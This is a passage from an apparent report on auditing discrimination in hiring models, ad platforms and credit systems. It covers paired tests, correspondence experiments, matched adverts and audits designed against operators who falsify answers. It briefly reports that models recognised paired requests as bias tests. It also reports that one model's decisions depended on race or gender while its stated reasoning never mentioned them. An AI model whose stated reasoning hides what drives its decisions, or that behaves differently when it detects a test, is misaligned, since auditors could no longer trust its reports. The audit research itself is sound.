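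The researchers then added Meta's name, location and description of its company culture. Mistral Small 24B's preference for Black candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking these three models to reason before answering removed the gap. It returned when the researchers told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, though this test used an earlier Claude model in place of Sonnet 4. Gender gaps followed a similar pattern, in favour of women. Removing the mentions of diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

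In one setting where Claude Sonnet 4 had a gap of 10 to 11 points, its decision on 63 résumés depended on the candidate's apparent race or gender, but its reasoning never mentioned either. An auditor should therefore use the operator's actual instructions when she can get them, and judge the model by its decisions.

### Why hiring tests point in different directions

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models with 24,024 pairs of candidates each. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose only the White candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White candidates. Most favoured Black candidates, by up to 3.0 points, and most of those tested for gender favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear preference by race or gender. Gao and colleagues call this a reversal between generations of models,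 but the older generation is a single model.

Vohra and Ravikiran tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and emergency triage, changing only the name. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and White names was −0.2 points, with an interval of −0.5 to 0.2. This is good evidence that names alone have little effect on these models in a bare prompt. It is consistent with the gaps Karvonen and Marks found, which were produced by company details that these prompts left out.

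The salary estimates Keita and colleagues collected favoured men, while most of the interview decisions favoured women. These are different outputs, and part of the gap came from the descriptive words. Earlier findings are also mixed. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites one study in which models writing hiring emails favoured White over Hispanic applicants, and another in which they favoured White women's names.

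Audit results can depend as much on the test as on the model. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) ran ten audit tools on ten models and found that the tools generally disagreed about which models were most biased. For age, two tools that force a choice between candidates showed bias in opposite directions. Vohra and Ravikiran found that being first on a list helped a candidate about as much as any demographic difference they measured. Auditors therefore need to report the model's version, the instructions, the cue and the type of decision with any finding such as "this model favours women".

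### Names carry more than race

A first name can suggest a person's education, income or citizenship as well as their race. A model that marks down applicants with a name common among Black Americans may be reacting to the low income it associates with that name. *AgentFairBench* acknowledges that its names do not isolate race for Hispanic applicants.

This matters less to the applicants, who lose the interview either way, than to anyone trying to prove why they lost it or to fix the model. The auditor can use many names per group so that no single name dominates the results. Keita and colleagues used at least 670 full names for each group. The auditor can also compare names that suggest different classes within one race and see how much of the gap reappears.

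Replacing the name with another cue does not solve the problem. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared cues such as names, dialect and explicit labels. Changing the type of cue for the same group altered models' responses more than changing the group while keeping the same type of cue. Reporting an effect of "names common among Black Americans" is therefore more accurate than reporting an effect of race.

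### Whether race can change while everything else stays the same

Some critics think paired tests have a more basic problem than the choice of cue. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues that they rest on a misunderstanding of race. In her account, slavery, segregation and immigration law created racial categories, and those categories shape what people's other characteristics mean. On this view, two applicants cannot be identical except for race, because changing the race changes what everything else on the page means. For example, a degree from Howard University, a historically Black institution, means something different for a White applicant than for a Black one.

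Hu and Kohler-Hausmann extended the argument to sex in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). They compare sex with religion, which does not exist separately from the beliefs and practices that make it up. In their view, it is therefore a mistake for diagrams to show sex as a separate cause of someone's career goals or choice of university department. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) likewise concludes that these methods might require an incoherent theory of what race is.

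One common reply is that a paired test changes the perception of race, which is easy to manipulate. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) question whether an effect of perceived race is the same as the discrimination that courts are asked to identify. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) offers a different reply, which treats race as a summary of lower-level facts, much as red is a summary of many shades. A bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson object both because it is crimson and because it is red, and nobody can change the object from red to blue without changing its shade. Similarly, changing race always means changing some of the lower-level facts, and the researcher has to state which ones and defend the choice.

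Even if the critics are right, an auditor can still definitively answer the narrower question of whether a model's decisions depend on the name, because the model is a function from text to decisions. Calling that dependence racial discrimination takes a further argument about what the name means and why the treatment is wrong. The critics' point is most damaging when a paired test finds no difference, because a model that ignores names may still penalise other things that are part of being Black in America.

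### Harm that a paired test holds constant

The hypothetical lender from earlier approves 76% of one group and 55% of the other, but it would pass a paired test on race alone because the test keeps postcode, income and credit history the same in both versions.

The auditor can test suspected proxy variables one at a time. Karvonen and Marks removed names from résumés and added membership of a college alumni network. Even without names, several models in the Meta setting favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, both historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory.

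*Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023) responds to Kohler-Hausmann by changing the attribute together with the features that depend on it. If a woman earns less than she would have earned as a man, her male counterpart in the test gets the higher income. This captures some of the harm that an ordinary paired test misses, but the auditor has to estimate the higher income, and the operator can dispute that estimate. Comparing selection rates doesn't require the estimate, but it also doesn't show which input is responsible.

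### Applications that look like a test

Edited applications can be implausible. The loan data that Arcuschin and colleagues used included a janitor earning $156,564 a year. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged possible fraud when the text described him as Caucasian and called his income strong when it described him as African American. The difference is striking, but few lenders will ever see such an applicant.

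A model may also detect that it is being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran gave models the same application under four names and asked for a ranking. The models produced a tie every time. When the models were asked what the request was for, their free-text answers described a test of bias or fairness 89% of the time. But they also produced a tie every time when the four applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so a tie may just be the sensible response to near-identical candidates. Either way, such a test does not show how the model would rank real applicants.

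The researchers avoided this by disguising the comparison. They put the names on applications of different quality, and rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at every quality level and list position. No single request looked like a test, and the models' responses identified it as a test without being asked only 2% of the time. The effect of race is visible only across many rankings, so it is harder to measure precisely. Sending each application in a separate request is simpler and gives the model no second version to compare, although an odd applicant may still look like a test.

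### Testing the model or the product

Most of these studies query a language model directly, but applicants deal with a product built on top of one. In its reply to Privacy International, Talenteria (2026) said it had moved from OpenAI's GPT-4 generation to GPT-5 models since the test, and had changed how it derives scoring criteria from a job description. Some customers can choose their own model. The company argued that the results might not describe the current product, because it releases a new version about once a month. It also accepted that AI scoring of CVs "may involve some variability".

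The software around a model can also introduce faults. When Privacy International told Talenteria to reject everyone who scored below 6, the platform rejected two technologist applications that had scored 2.83 but not others with the same score. No test of OpenAI's model could have uncovered this fault. But some differences between a model and a product may matter little. Vohra and Ravikiran had models submit decisions through a software command, as they would inside a larger program, and the results barely changed.

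An auditor who can open an employer account, as Privacy International did, can run paired tests on the product itself. She should record the date, the version and every setting, and repeat the test after major updates. She still won't know how a particular employer has configured the software or whether its recruiters follow the scores, which is one reason researchers also send applications to real employers.

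## Experiments on live systems that do not reveal their decisions

A job applicant learns only whether a large company contacts her, so she can't send its screening software two CVs and see the scores. Auditors of such systems control the inputs, record visible outcomes, such as a phone call or the make-up of an advert's audience, and infer the hidden decision from them.

### Fictitious applications

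In a correspondence experiment, researchers apply for real jobs in the names of invented people and count the replies. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2021), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US employers.

*A Discrimination Report Card* (2023) describes an experiment on companies from the 2018 Fortune 500 list that advertised entry-level jobs in enough different places. The researchers aimed to sample 125 jobs per company, in five waves of 25, and to send each job four pairs of applications. Some vacancies closed before all eight applications had gone out. One applicant in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. The researchers assigned education, work history and other details at random so that these would balance out between the groups. They then monitored the applicants'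 phone numbers and email addresses.

Employers contacted applicants with Black names 2.1 percentage points less often than applicants with white names. Kline and colleagues found that this gap had a standard deviation of 1.9 points across companies, so it was 4 points at a company one standard deviation above the average and almost zero at a company one standard deviation below. The average gender gap was not significant, but its standard deviation was 2.7 points, because some companies favoured women and others favoured men. Applicants over 40 heard back 0.6 points less often, according to a summary by the research centre J-PAL.

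It is much harder to reach a conclusion about one company. A company that received the full set had 500 applications from each group. If it contacted a quarter of them, and each reply was independent of the others, the margin of error on its gap would be

1.96 × √[0.25 × 0.75 × (1/500 + 1/500)] = 5.4 percentage points

This is more than twice the average gap. Sending all eight applications to the same job reduces the margin, because a job that contacts everyone or nobody adds nothing to the gap. Kline and colleagues limited the expected share of false alarms to 5% and identified 23 companies that discriminated against Black applicants, so about one of the 23 may be a false alarm. Some of the other 85 companies may also discriminate, but with gaps too small for the experiment to detect.

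Individual jobs provide even less evidence. *Audits as Evidence* (2019) reanalysed an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan that sent four applications to each job. Among jobs where the employer contacted one, two or three applicants, at least half of the employers discriminated by race. Among jobs where the employer contacted nobody, the share could be as low as 5%.

### Why a missing callback has no single culprit

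A correspondence experiment cannot distinguish a biased algorithm from biased recruiters, because both can produce the same pattern of replies. Suppose two employers each contact 25% of applicants with White names and 23% of those with Black names. At the first, software passes 50% of the White group and 46% of the Black group to recruiters, who contact half of each. At the second, software passes 50% of both groups, and recruiters contact 50% of the White applicants they see and 46% of the Black applicants.

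To tell whether the screening software or the recruiters caused a difference in outcomes between the two sets of names, an auditor needs either the employer's record of who passed each stage or a paired test of the software with the employer's settings. If the software treats both sets of names alike, the recruiters are the more likely cause.

An applicant may also hear nothing because the job has been filled or a message was lost. Random assignment spreads such accidents evenly between the groups, so they do not bias the gap, but they make it impossible to say why any one applicant heard nothing. The experiment also stops at first contact, so it does not measure job offers. It works poorly for employers that screen people with games or video interviews, because somebody has to play the games or appear on camera. As in paired tests, names also signal more than race.

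The main ethical objection is that employers have not agreed to take part. Recruiters waste time on people who do not exist, and an invented applicant might take an interview slot from a real one. Researchers can reduce the harm by sending few applications to each job and turning down invitations quickly. They also need to check whether a recruitment site's terms forbid false profiles.

### Matched adverts

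Some people never get as far as applying, because they never see the advert. When a user opens Facebook, adverts compete for her attention in an auction. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that its owner, Meta, uses to rank them:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + advert quality

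The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the advert. Suppose an employer bids $5 per click on a job advert, and Meta predicts a 3% chance that a man will click and a 2% chance that a woman will. If we ignore the advert's quality, it is worth $0.15 for him and $0.10 for her. If a rival advert is worth $0.12 for both, he sees the job and she does not, although the employer wanted to reach both.

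An auditor can buy a job advert and find that 65% of the people who saw it were men. But more men may have been online that day, or other advertisers may have been paying more to reach women. She therefore runs the advert at the same time as one for a different job, with the same budget and target audience, so that these influences affect both equally. If men make up 65% of the people who saw one advert and 40% of those who saw the other, the platform must have responded to the adverts' content.

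*Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) compared job adverts run on Facebook at the same time and with the same target audience. Adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was over 90% male and over 70% White, while adverts for janitors reached one that was over 65% female and over 75% Black. Such comparisons need matching budgets because a larger daily budget alone raised the share of women in the audience.

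The researchers also tested whether the skew came from users' reactions. They made stereotypically masculine and feminine pictures almost transparent, so that people saw only a white square, and targeted the adverts at all US users. The audience for the adverts with hidden masculine pictures was still about 60% men, compared with about 45% for the feminine ones, so Facebook's software was evidently classifying the pictures itself.

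Lumber work and cleaning need different skills, which could explain why a platform shows their adverts to different people. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) therefore paired jobs with similar requirements at companies with different workforces. One pair advertised for delivery drivers at Domino's, where 98% of drivers were men, and at Instacart, where more than half were women. In all three runs, Facebook showed the Domino's advert to an audience with a larger share of men. Netflix employed a larger share of women in technical jobs than Nvidia, and Facebook showed Netflix's advert for software engineers to an audience with a larger share of women. Adverts for sales staff at a jeweller's and a car dealership followed the same pattern, with more women seeing the jeweller's. The skew shrank but did not disappear when the researchers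 asked Facebook to reach as many people as possible instead of the people most likely to apply.

On LinkedIn, only one of nine runs showed a significant difference, and it was in the opposite direction from the one expected. Nine tests at the 5% level have a 37% chance of producing at least one false positive, so that one result is weak evidence of skew.

The design shows that something other than qualifications affects who sees an advert, but not that the platform's predictions are wrong. Women may be more likely than men to click on the Instacart advert, in which case an accurate prediction would produce the same skew. The experiment can't settle whether that excuses the platform, which is a legal and moral question.

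### Working out who saw the advert

LinkedIn told advertisers which counties their viewers lived in, but not their gender. The researchers got around this with North Carolina's public voter records, which list each voter's name, county and gender. They uploaded a target audience of men from half the state's counties and women from the other half. Anyone in the first half who saw the advert had to be a man. One LinkedIn run gave these counts:

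| | Men | Women | County withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino's | 241 | 233 | 332 |
| Instacart | 194 | 232 | 331 |

Women made up 49.2% of the identified viewers for Domino's and 54.5% for Instacart. The *z*-test used earlier for selection rates gives 1.6, below the 1.96 needed for significance. LinkedIn withheld the county wherever two or fewer people had seen the advert, which removed over 40% of viewers from the data for this run. Imana and colleagues assumed that these viewers had the same gender mix as the rest, but could not check this.

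An auditor who infers a trait from location can also mistake an effect of location for an effect of the trait. Ali and colleagues used the method for race, with an audience made up of White voters from one set of areas and Black voters from another. Suppose a platform ignores race but shows a housing advert mostly in Charlotte, so that 60% of viewers live in the areas from which the auditor drew Black voters. She would conclude that 60% of viewers were Black. If she repeats the test with the areas swapped, she will get 40%, and the average of the two results is the correct 50%.

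The 2021 experiments cost close to $5,000, at up to $50 per advert, and took months to prepare. The adverts linked to real vacancies, so nobody who clicked wasted time on an invented job. The researchers had the same access as any ordinary advertiser and did not need fake accounts. However, people on the voter rolls became part of an experiment without knowing it.

### Meta's correction and the rulings since

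In 2022 Meta settled a case with the US Department of Justice by agreeing to change how it delivers housing adverts. Its Variance Reduction System adjusts bids while an advert is running to bring the audience closer to a target mix. The settlement measures the remaining difference as

variance = ½ × sum over groups of |target share of views − actual share of views|

If the target is 50% men and 50% women, and the advert's views are split 40% to 60%, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%.

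Imana, Shen and colleagues tested the system from outside with 36 pairs of identical adverts. They labelled one advert in each pair as housing, which switches the system on. Meta requires housing adverts to carry the label, so they used adverts for other things, such as golf and insurance. The variance by race was above 10% in all 18 tests without the system. With the system, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15.

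The researchers could not see Meta's target mix, so they estimated it by averaging the audience mixes of the adverts that had the system switched on. Those mixes would be close to their own average even if Meta were aiming at the wrong target. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the system makes audiences more uniform, but weaker evidence that it gives them the right mix. The two adverts in each pair went to separate audiences so that they would not bid against each other, which means competition from other advertisers may have differed between them. Repeating each test on three audiences reduces this risk.

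Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts, where it appeared to have a much smaller effect. The audience for a hair product advert was 60–65% Black without the system, 43–44% Black when the advert was labelled as housing, and 55–60% Black when it was labelled as a job or credit advert. This comparison used only one advert, on three audiences.

Across the 36 pairs, adverts with the correction system on reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost 12% more. Balance under the settlement is measured by views instead of people, so an advert that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times counts as perfectly balanced.

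Google's reports have a different gap because they label the gender of some users "unknown", and these users may more often be poorer or non-binary. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, worked with a US state agency that was advertising help for small businesses on Google Search. The adverts consistently reached more users labelled male than female. If 400 of 1,000 views come from men, 300 from women and 300 from unknown users, women make up 43% of the labelled views but anywhere from 30% to 60% of the total. The study compared a real campaign with the state's population and did not use matched adverts, so it measured who missed out but did not isolate Google's part in it.

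European equality bodies have acted on similar evidence. The campaign group Global Witness bought Facebook ads for real vacancies, using neutral wording and pictures, and found that Facebook showed mechanics' jobs mostly to men and teaching jobs mostly to women. In 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta's algorithm discriminated by gender, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (2026). The institute did not find discrimination by age. Meta argued that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. In late 2025 France's equality body also found unlawful discrimination and gave Meta three months to correct it.

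### Automated test accounts

An auditor can also study a platform with test accounts, often called sock puppets. She creates two sets of accounts that differ only in one attribute, such as stated gender, has a program visit the same pages with each, and records what the platform shows them. Using this method, Datta and colleagues found in 2015 that Google showed fewer adverts for high-paying jobs to accounts marked as female. They could not tell whether Google's algorithm or competition between advertisers was responsible.

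She should count accounts, not adverts, when she tests for significance. If one account sees the same advert 50 times, the platform may have made only one decision about that account. She also has to run both sets of accounts at the same time and keep their behaviour the same. A study of Twitter's personalised feed identified two possible influences on its results, how long its accounts stayed logged in and how far they scrolled.

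Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, in *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too*, describe the difficulties of using test accounts. Each account may need its own device and a verified phone number, and building a realistic history takes time. Most platforms forbid such accounts. Facebook has shut down accounts used for research and threatened to sue researchers who scraped its pages. Even a realistic test account has no real friends or past, so it may not receive what a real person would.

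### Pooling people's own records

Real users can supply data that test accounts cannot. In the openSCHUFA project, people in Germany requested their own records from the credit bureau SCHUFA and donated them so that analysts could study its secret scoring method. On social media, people who suspect that a platform is showing their posts to fewer users without telling them can compare their view counts.

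*Insights from an experiment crowdsourcing data from thousands of US Amazon users* (2024) explains that people can donate data by sharing files they have downloaded from a service, installing a browser extension that records what they see, or sending screenshots. Browser extensions miss most social media use, since 98.3% of Facebook users visit it through a phone app. Donated records may also contain information about other people. One safeguard is to process the records on the donor's device and send researchers only the data they need.

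Donors also differ from other users. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compared 237 people who donated their conversations with Character.AI chatbots with survey participants who did not. The donors were more likely to be single, had used chatbots for longer and told the chatbots more about themselves. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) cites research in which people who trusted the researchers were more willing to donate, and TikTok users were less likely to complete a donation than users of YouTube, Facebook or Instagram.

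To see what this does to an estimate, suppose a credit bureau gives poor scores to 20% of group *a* and 30% of group *b*. Let *p* be the true share with poor scores, and let *r* be how many times likelier people with poor scores are to donate than everyone else. Among donors, the share with poor scores is

*rp* / (*rp* + 1 − *p*)

| Share with poor scores | Group *a* | Group *b* | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
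| Everyone | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| Donors, if *r* = 3 in both groups | 43% | 56% | 13 points |
| Donors, if *r* = 3 in *a* and 1.5 in *b* | 43% | 39% | −4 points |

In the last row, the group that the bureau treats worse appears to do better. Collecting more donations would not fix this, and weighting donors to match the population's age and sex would help only if those traits explained why people with poor scores donate more.

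The odds ratio is more robust to self-selection, which multiplies the odds of a poor score, *p* / (1 − *p*), by *r*. If *r* is the same in both groups, it cancels when the auditor divides one group's odds by the other's. The odds ratio is 1.71 both for the whole population and for the donors in the second row. She can also report how much self-selection would have to differ between the groups to explain her result. Here, people with poor scores would have to be 1.71 times as over-represented among donors in group *b* as in group *a*.

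The chatbot study corrected for self-selection with a Heckman model, which estimates who donates and adjusts the main results to match. This requires data on non-donors, so a project that has data only on donors can't use it. It is better to recruit people before they have seen their records, so that a poor score can't be their reason for volunteering, although some may still drop out after seeing it.

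In studies of reduced visibility, a user can see that a post had 200 views, but not how many it would have had without interference. The count may be low because her followers were offline or the post was dull. Users whose figures have recently dropped are also the most likely to join the study, and many of those figures would have recovered anyway. A stronger design enrols users before any drop and randomly assigns them to post with or without a suspected trigger, such as a particular word.

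### Letting outsiders query the platform

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann propose that platforms help outsiders to run a cleaner experiment. Their method examines the relevance score, the platform's prediction of how likely a user is to engage with a post or advert:

1. The auditor recruits volunteers whose group she knows, and uploads an advert and a list of the people in each group.
2. The platform calculates the advert's relevance to each person, holding influences such as the time of day constant.
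3. It counts how many people in each group received each score, adds random noise to the counts to protect individuals, and returns them.
4. The auditor compares the groups.

No advert has to run, so competing advertisers and users' online habits cannot affect the result. The platform keeps its code secret, and the participants have agreed to take part. For a job advert, the auditor compares only qualified people, and needs at least this many in each group:

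(8 / *α*²) × ln(3 × number of groups × number of possible scores / *δ*)

Here *α* is the largest gap she will tolerate and *δ* is the acceptable chance of error. With two groups, 100 possible scores, *α* = 0.2 and *δ* = 0.05, she needs 1,879 people per group, compared with 450 if the platform added no noise. If *α* is reduced to 0.05, she needs about 30,000 per group.

The result also depends on how the auditor measures the gap between groups. In this calculation, the auditor compares the share of each group that receives each exact score. Suppose women's scores are spread evenly from 1 to 50 and men's from 51 to 100. The shares differ by only 2 percentage points at any one score, so the platform passes. For continuous scores, Imana and colleagues instead compare the share of each group that scores above a given level. Here, all the men and none of the women score above 50. An auditor should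 use that comparison for any scale with many possible scores.

Noise added to protect privacy also makes small effects in minority groups harder to detect, as *The Accountability Paradox* (2025) points out. The paper estimates that a large platform would need 6 to 12 months to build a privacy-protected query system and suggests that regulators could require one. Such a system would not help a user find out whether a platform had hidden her posts, because she would need the details of her own case.

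The EU's Digital Services Act requires independent annual audits of the largest platforms, but *Beyond the Checkbox* (Srba, 2026) notes that researchers have paid little attention to how auditors carry them out. In the US, the reviewer who checks Meta's compliance with the housing settlement receives only totals that Meta has prepared and does not run test adverts. Privacy-protected queries would let such a reviewer run her own experiment, provided the platform answered them with the same algorithm it uses for everyone else.

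## Designing audits for operators who may not answer honestly

The methods so far mostly assume that an operator's answers are genuine, but an operator may treat audit queries differently from ordinary traffic or change the model after the audit. An auditor usually cannot detect this from the answers alone, but she can work out how much they guarantee and design the audit so that they guarantee more.

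### The audit as a game

Researchers model the problem as a game between auditor and operator. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, use these rules:

1. The operator declares what type of model it uses, such as linear models or decision trees. Every model of that type belongs to the class of possible models.
2. The auditor has a query budget, *B*. She asks for decisions on up to *B* people, and can choose each person after seeing the earlier answers.
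3. After the audit, the operator may switch to any model in the class that gives the same answers for those people. The auditor could detect any other switch by repeating her queries.

The auditor wants to know how far the gap in selection rates could move without contradicting the answers she received. She finds the largest and smallest gaps among all models in the class that agree with those answers. The wider this range, the less the audit guarantees.

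### Why no choice of queries beats a random sample

Suppose a lender could receive applications from 1,000 people in each of two groups. The auditor asks about 100 from each, and the lender approves 60 from group *a* and 55 from group *b*. If the lender's model is flexible enough to give any decision to anyone, the auditor learns nothing from these answers about the other 900 people in each group. The approval rate could be anywhere from 6% to 96% in group *a* and from 5.5% to 95.5% in group *b*. The gap (*a* minus *b*) therefore lies between −89.5 and 90.5 percentage points, a range of 180 points.

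Asking about different people can move this range but cannot shrink it. If the 100 people from group *a* all turned out to be refusals and the 100 from group *b* all approvals, the range would be −100 to 80, which is still 180 points wide. Godinot and colleagues prove that for such a flexible model

width of the range = 2 − (share of group *a* queried + share of group *b* queried)

which here is 2 − (0.1 + 0.1) = 1.8. Only the number of people queried from each group matters. A random sample with the same numbers does equally well, so no query strategy can beat it.

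A random sample is still a good way to estimate the gap if the operator is honest, but it guarantees nothing about decisions the auditor did not ask for.

Most real models cannot give just any decision to any person. Godinot and colleagues tested four types of model on three datasets and audited 10% of the people in each. Linear models left little room for change on the two larger datasets. The most flexible models left almost the whole range open on two of the three datasets. An auditor therefore gains a lot by establishing that the operator uses a simple type of model. If she does not know the type, she must assume that any decision is possible.

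### How much can change after the audit

In August 2026, Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much a gap could still grow if the auditor spent her budget as well as possible. Suppose the model she certifies approves 600 of the 1,000 people in group *a* and 550 of the 1,000 in group *b*, a gap of 5 points. The gap would widen if the lender approved more of the 400 people it refuses in group *a*, or refused more of the 550 it approves in group *b*. Call the total number of these people *N*, here 950. Each query can fix at most one of their decisions, so

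possible increase in the gap ≥ (*N* − *B*) / *s*

where *s* is the size of the larger group, and the bound is zero if *B* exceeds *N*. With 200 queries, the gap could still grow by (950 − 200) / 1,000 = 75 points. Even this assumes that all 200 queries happen to land on those 950 people. A typical random sample of 100 from each group would fix only 95 of their decisions and leave room for an increase of 85.5 points. The formula counts only a widening of the existing gap, although the gap could also reverse.

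An auditor who concentrated on those 950 people would get a distorted estimate of the gap. Verma and colleagues therefore add a tolerance, *α*, which is how far the size of the gap in her sample may differ from the certified model's true gap. (It is not the largest gap the law allows.) If she queries equal numbers from two groups of equal size, the bound becomes

possible increase in the gap ≥ [*N* − (*B* / 2) × (1 + certified gap + *α*)] / *s*

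For the hypothetical lender, this gives:

| Query budget | No tolerance condition | *α* = 20 points | *α* = 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 75 points | 82.5 points | 84 points |
| 500 | 45 points | 63.8 points | 67.5 points |
| 1,000 | 0 points | 32.5 points | 40 points |

A looser tolerance gives the auditor more freedom to query the people who matter most, so less can change afterwards, but it makes her estimate less accurate. Her query budget matters much more than the tolerance, but even if she queried half of all possible applicants with a tolerance of 5 points, the gap could still grow by 40 points.

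These figures describe an operator that can give any decision to anyone. Verma and colleagues found that less could change than the formulas allow when they tested logistic regression and neural networks, and that very little could change for logistic regression on the COMPAS data once the budget exceeded about 50 queries. The bounds also apply only to a single audit. If the auditor returns later with a new random sample, she can measure the current model's gap in the usual way, provided the answers are genuine.

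### Comparing official answers with a second source

Regulators may receive a company's answers through an official interface built for audits. In a two-source audit, the auditor compares those answers with the decisions ordinary users receive, which she collects from the public website or donated records. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) works out how many mismatches she should expect from an honest company.

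Some mismatches are innocent because the two sources record different things. An official hiring interface might have a field for gender, while the public application form asks only for a name. The auditor must then infer gender from first names. A simple rule based on the last letters of French names was right 94.2% of the time. If she cross-checks 127 people, an honest company will produce about 7 mismatches on average (127 × 0.058), and more than 12 only about 3% of the time. She can treat 13 or more as evidence that the sources really differ.

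In one simulation, a company's real model had an impact ratio of 0.24, but its official answers met the 0.8 threshold. With 127 cross-checks out of a budget of 750 queries, the method detected the difference 70% of the time. More cross-checks would raise this rate but leave fewer queries for measuring the impact ratio.

The auditor must estimate the accuracy of her matching from independent data, such as a census, because she cannot trust an estimate of expected mismatches based on the company's figures. She also needs a second source that shows what ordinary users get. This is realistic for social networks, and researchers found discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and its public one during the 2024 European elections. It is much harder for a lender, whose decisions are private. A mismatch does not prove dishonesty, since the official interface may run an older version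 of the model.

### Hiding which queries belong to the audit

An operator cannot single out audit queries if it does not know which ones they are. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, designed a way to conceal them:

1. The auditor and the operator agree on a long list of people, say 2,000.
2. The operator records a decision for everyone on the list and sends the auditor a digital fingerprint of the results, so that she can detect any later alteration.
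3. The auditor picks 400 people at random and fetches their decisions by private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique that does not reveal which entries she read.

The operator does not have to alter its model, and fetching an entry from a one-gigabyte database takes about 0.12 seconds.

Concealment makes false answers harder to target, but the auditor still needs a way to recognise them. She therefore includes some check cases, whose true decisions she already knows, perhaps because she obtained them earlier through the operator's public service. Her chance of catching at least one false answer is

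1 − (1 − *q* × share of answers that are false)ᵏ

where *k* is the number of check cases and *q* is the chance that the operator fails to recognise a check case. If 5% of the answers are false and *q* is 0.8, 20 check cases give her a 56% chance and 50 give her 87%.

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues estimated detection rates for operators trying to hide half of their true gap, with 50 check cases:

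| Data and groups compared | Open audit | Concealed audit |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, by race | 68% | 90% |
| Credit card default, by gender | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, by language | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The figure in the last row is so low because the true gap was under 1 point and the smaller group made up only 8% of the list, so the operator would have needed few false answers. The figures for concealed audits are probably too high, because they are calculated for an operator who falsifies enough answers to be confident of passing, or to remove the gap completely, when fewer might be enough.

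Someone must also compel the operator to take part. The people on the list must resemble those the system assesses, because the operator knows who is on it and the audit's findings apply only to those people. Concealment does not stop the operator from changing its model later.

### Pooling answers from many participants

A single auditor may not have enough realistic cases, and the hospitals or employers that have them may be unable to share them. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée et al., 2026) proposes an audit in which each participant queries the system with its own cases. Participants share only four counts: for each of two groups, the number of people they asked about and the number of those who received a positive decision. Adding up the counts gives the same gap between the groups' rates of positive decisions as if one auditor had held all the cases.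 Averaging the participants' separate gaps would not, because they serve different populations.

A participant might report false counts to help the operator. In one test without safeguards, two such participants out of 22 reduced the measured gap from 23 points to below the 5-point limit.

To prevent this, participants report in rounds of 300 queries, and the method compares each participant's new counts with its own earlier ones. It then multiplies the new counts by

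weight = 1 / (1 + *S*)²

where *S* is the number of standard deviations by which they depart from the participant's record. Suppose that 40% of a hospital's patients from one group have received positive decisions so far. In a new round with 150 such patients, the expected number is 60, with a standard deviation of √(150 × 0.4 × 0.6) = 6. If the hospital reports 90, *S* is 5 and the weight is 1/36, or about 3%. The method makes the same comparison for the other group's positive decisions and for the mix of groups, and uses the largest of the three deviations, up to a maximum of 8.

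The method does not compare participants with one another, so it does not penalise an honest hospital for having unusual patients. Taking the median of the participants' results would be simpler, but it can exclude the people who make the pool representative.

Biswas and colleagues tested the new method on a language model that predicted people's occupations from their biographies. The audits combined 20 honest participants with between 1 and 19 false reporters. Without a defence, 97% of the audits wrongly declared the model fair. Using the median reduced this to 24%, and the new method reduced it to 3%. The new method was wrong only when the true gap was 6.3 points, just above the limit of 5. Auditors should therefore be cautious when a pooled result is close to the limit.

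These results assume that an organiser has vetted the participants, so that nobody joins under several names, and that the false reporters do not coordinate. The weighting measures consistency, so it cannot show that a participant's first report was true. The participants also have to assume the operator answers them as it answers everyone else. This assumption is more plausible when ordinary customers send the queries, but pooling does not test it.

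### Proving which model made the decisions

Cryptography can tie an audit to a particular model without revealing how the model works. The operator first publishes a commitment, a code that hides the model but lets the auditor detect any later substitution. The operator then provides a zero-knowledge proof that a statement about the committed model is true, for example that its selection rates for two groups differ by less than 5 percentage points. The auditor can verify the proof without learning anything else about the model.

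*FairZK* (2025) describes a system that produced a proof of fairness for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. But a proof about a sealed model does not show that customers' decisions come from it. Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, add that link:

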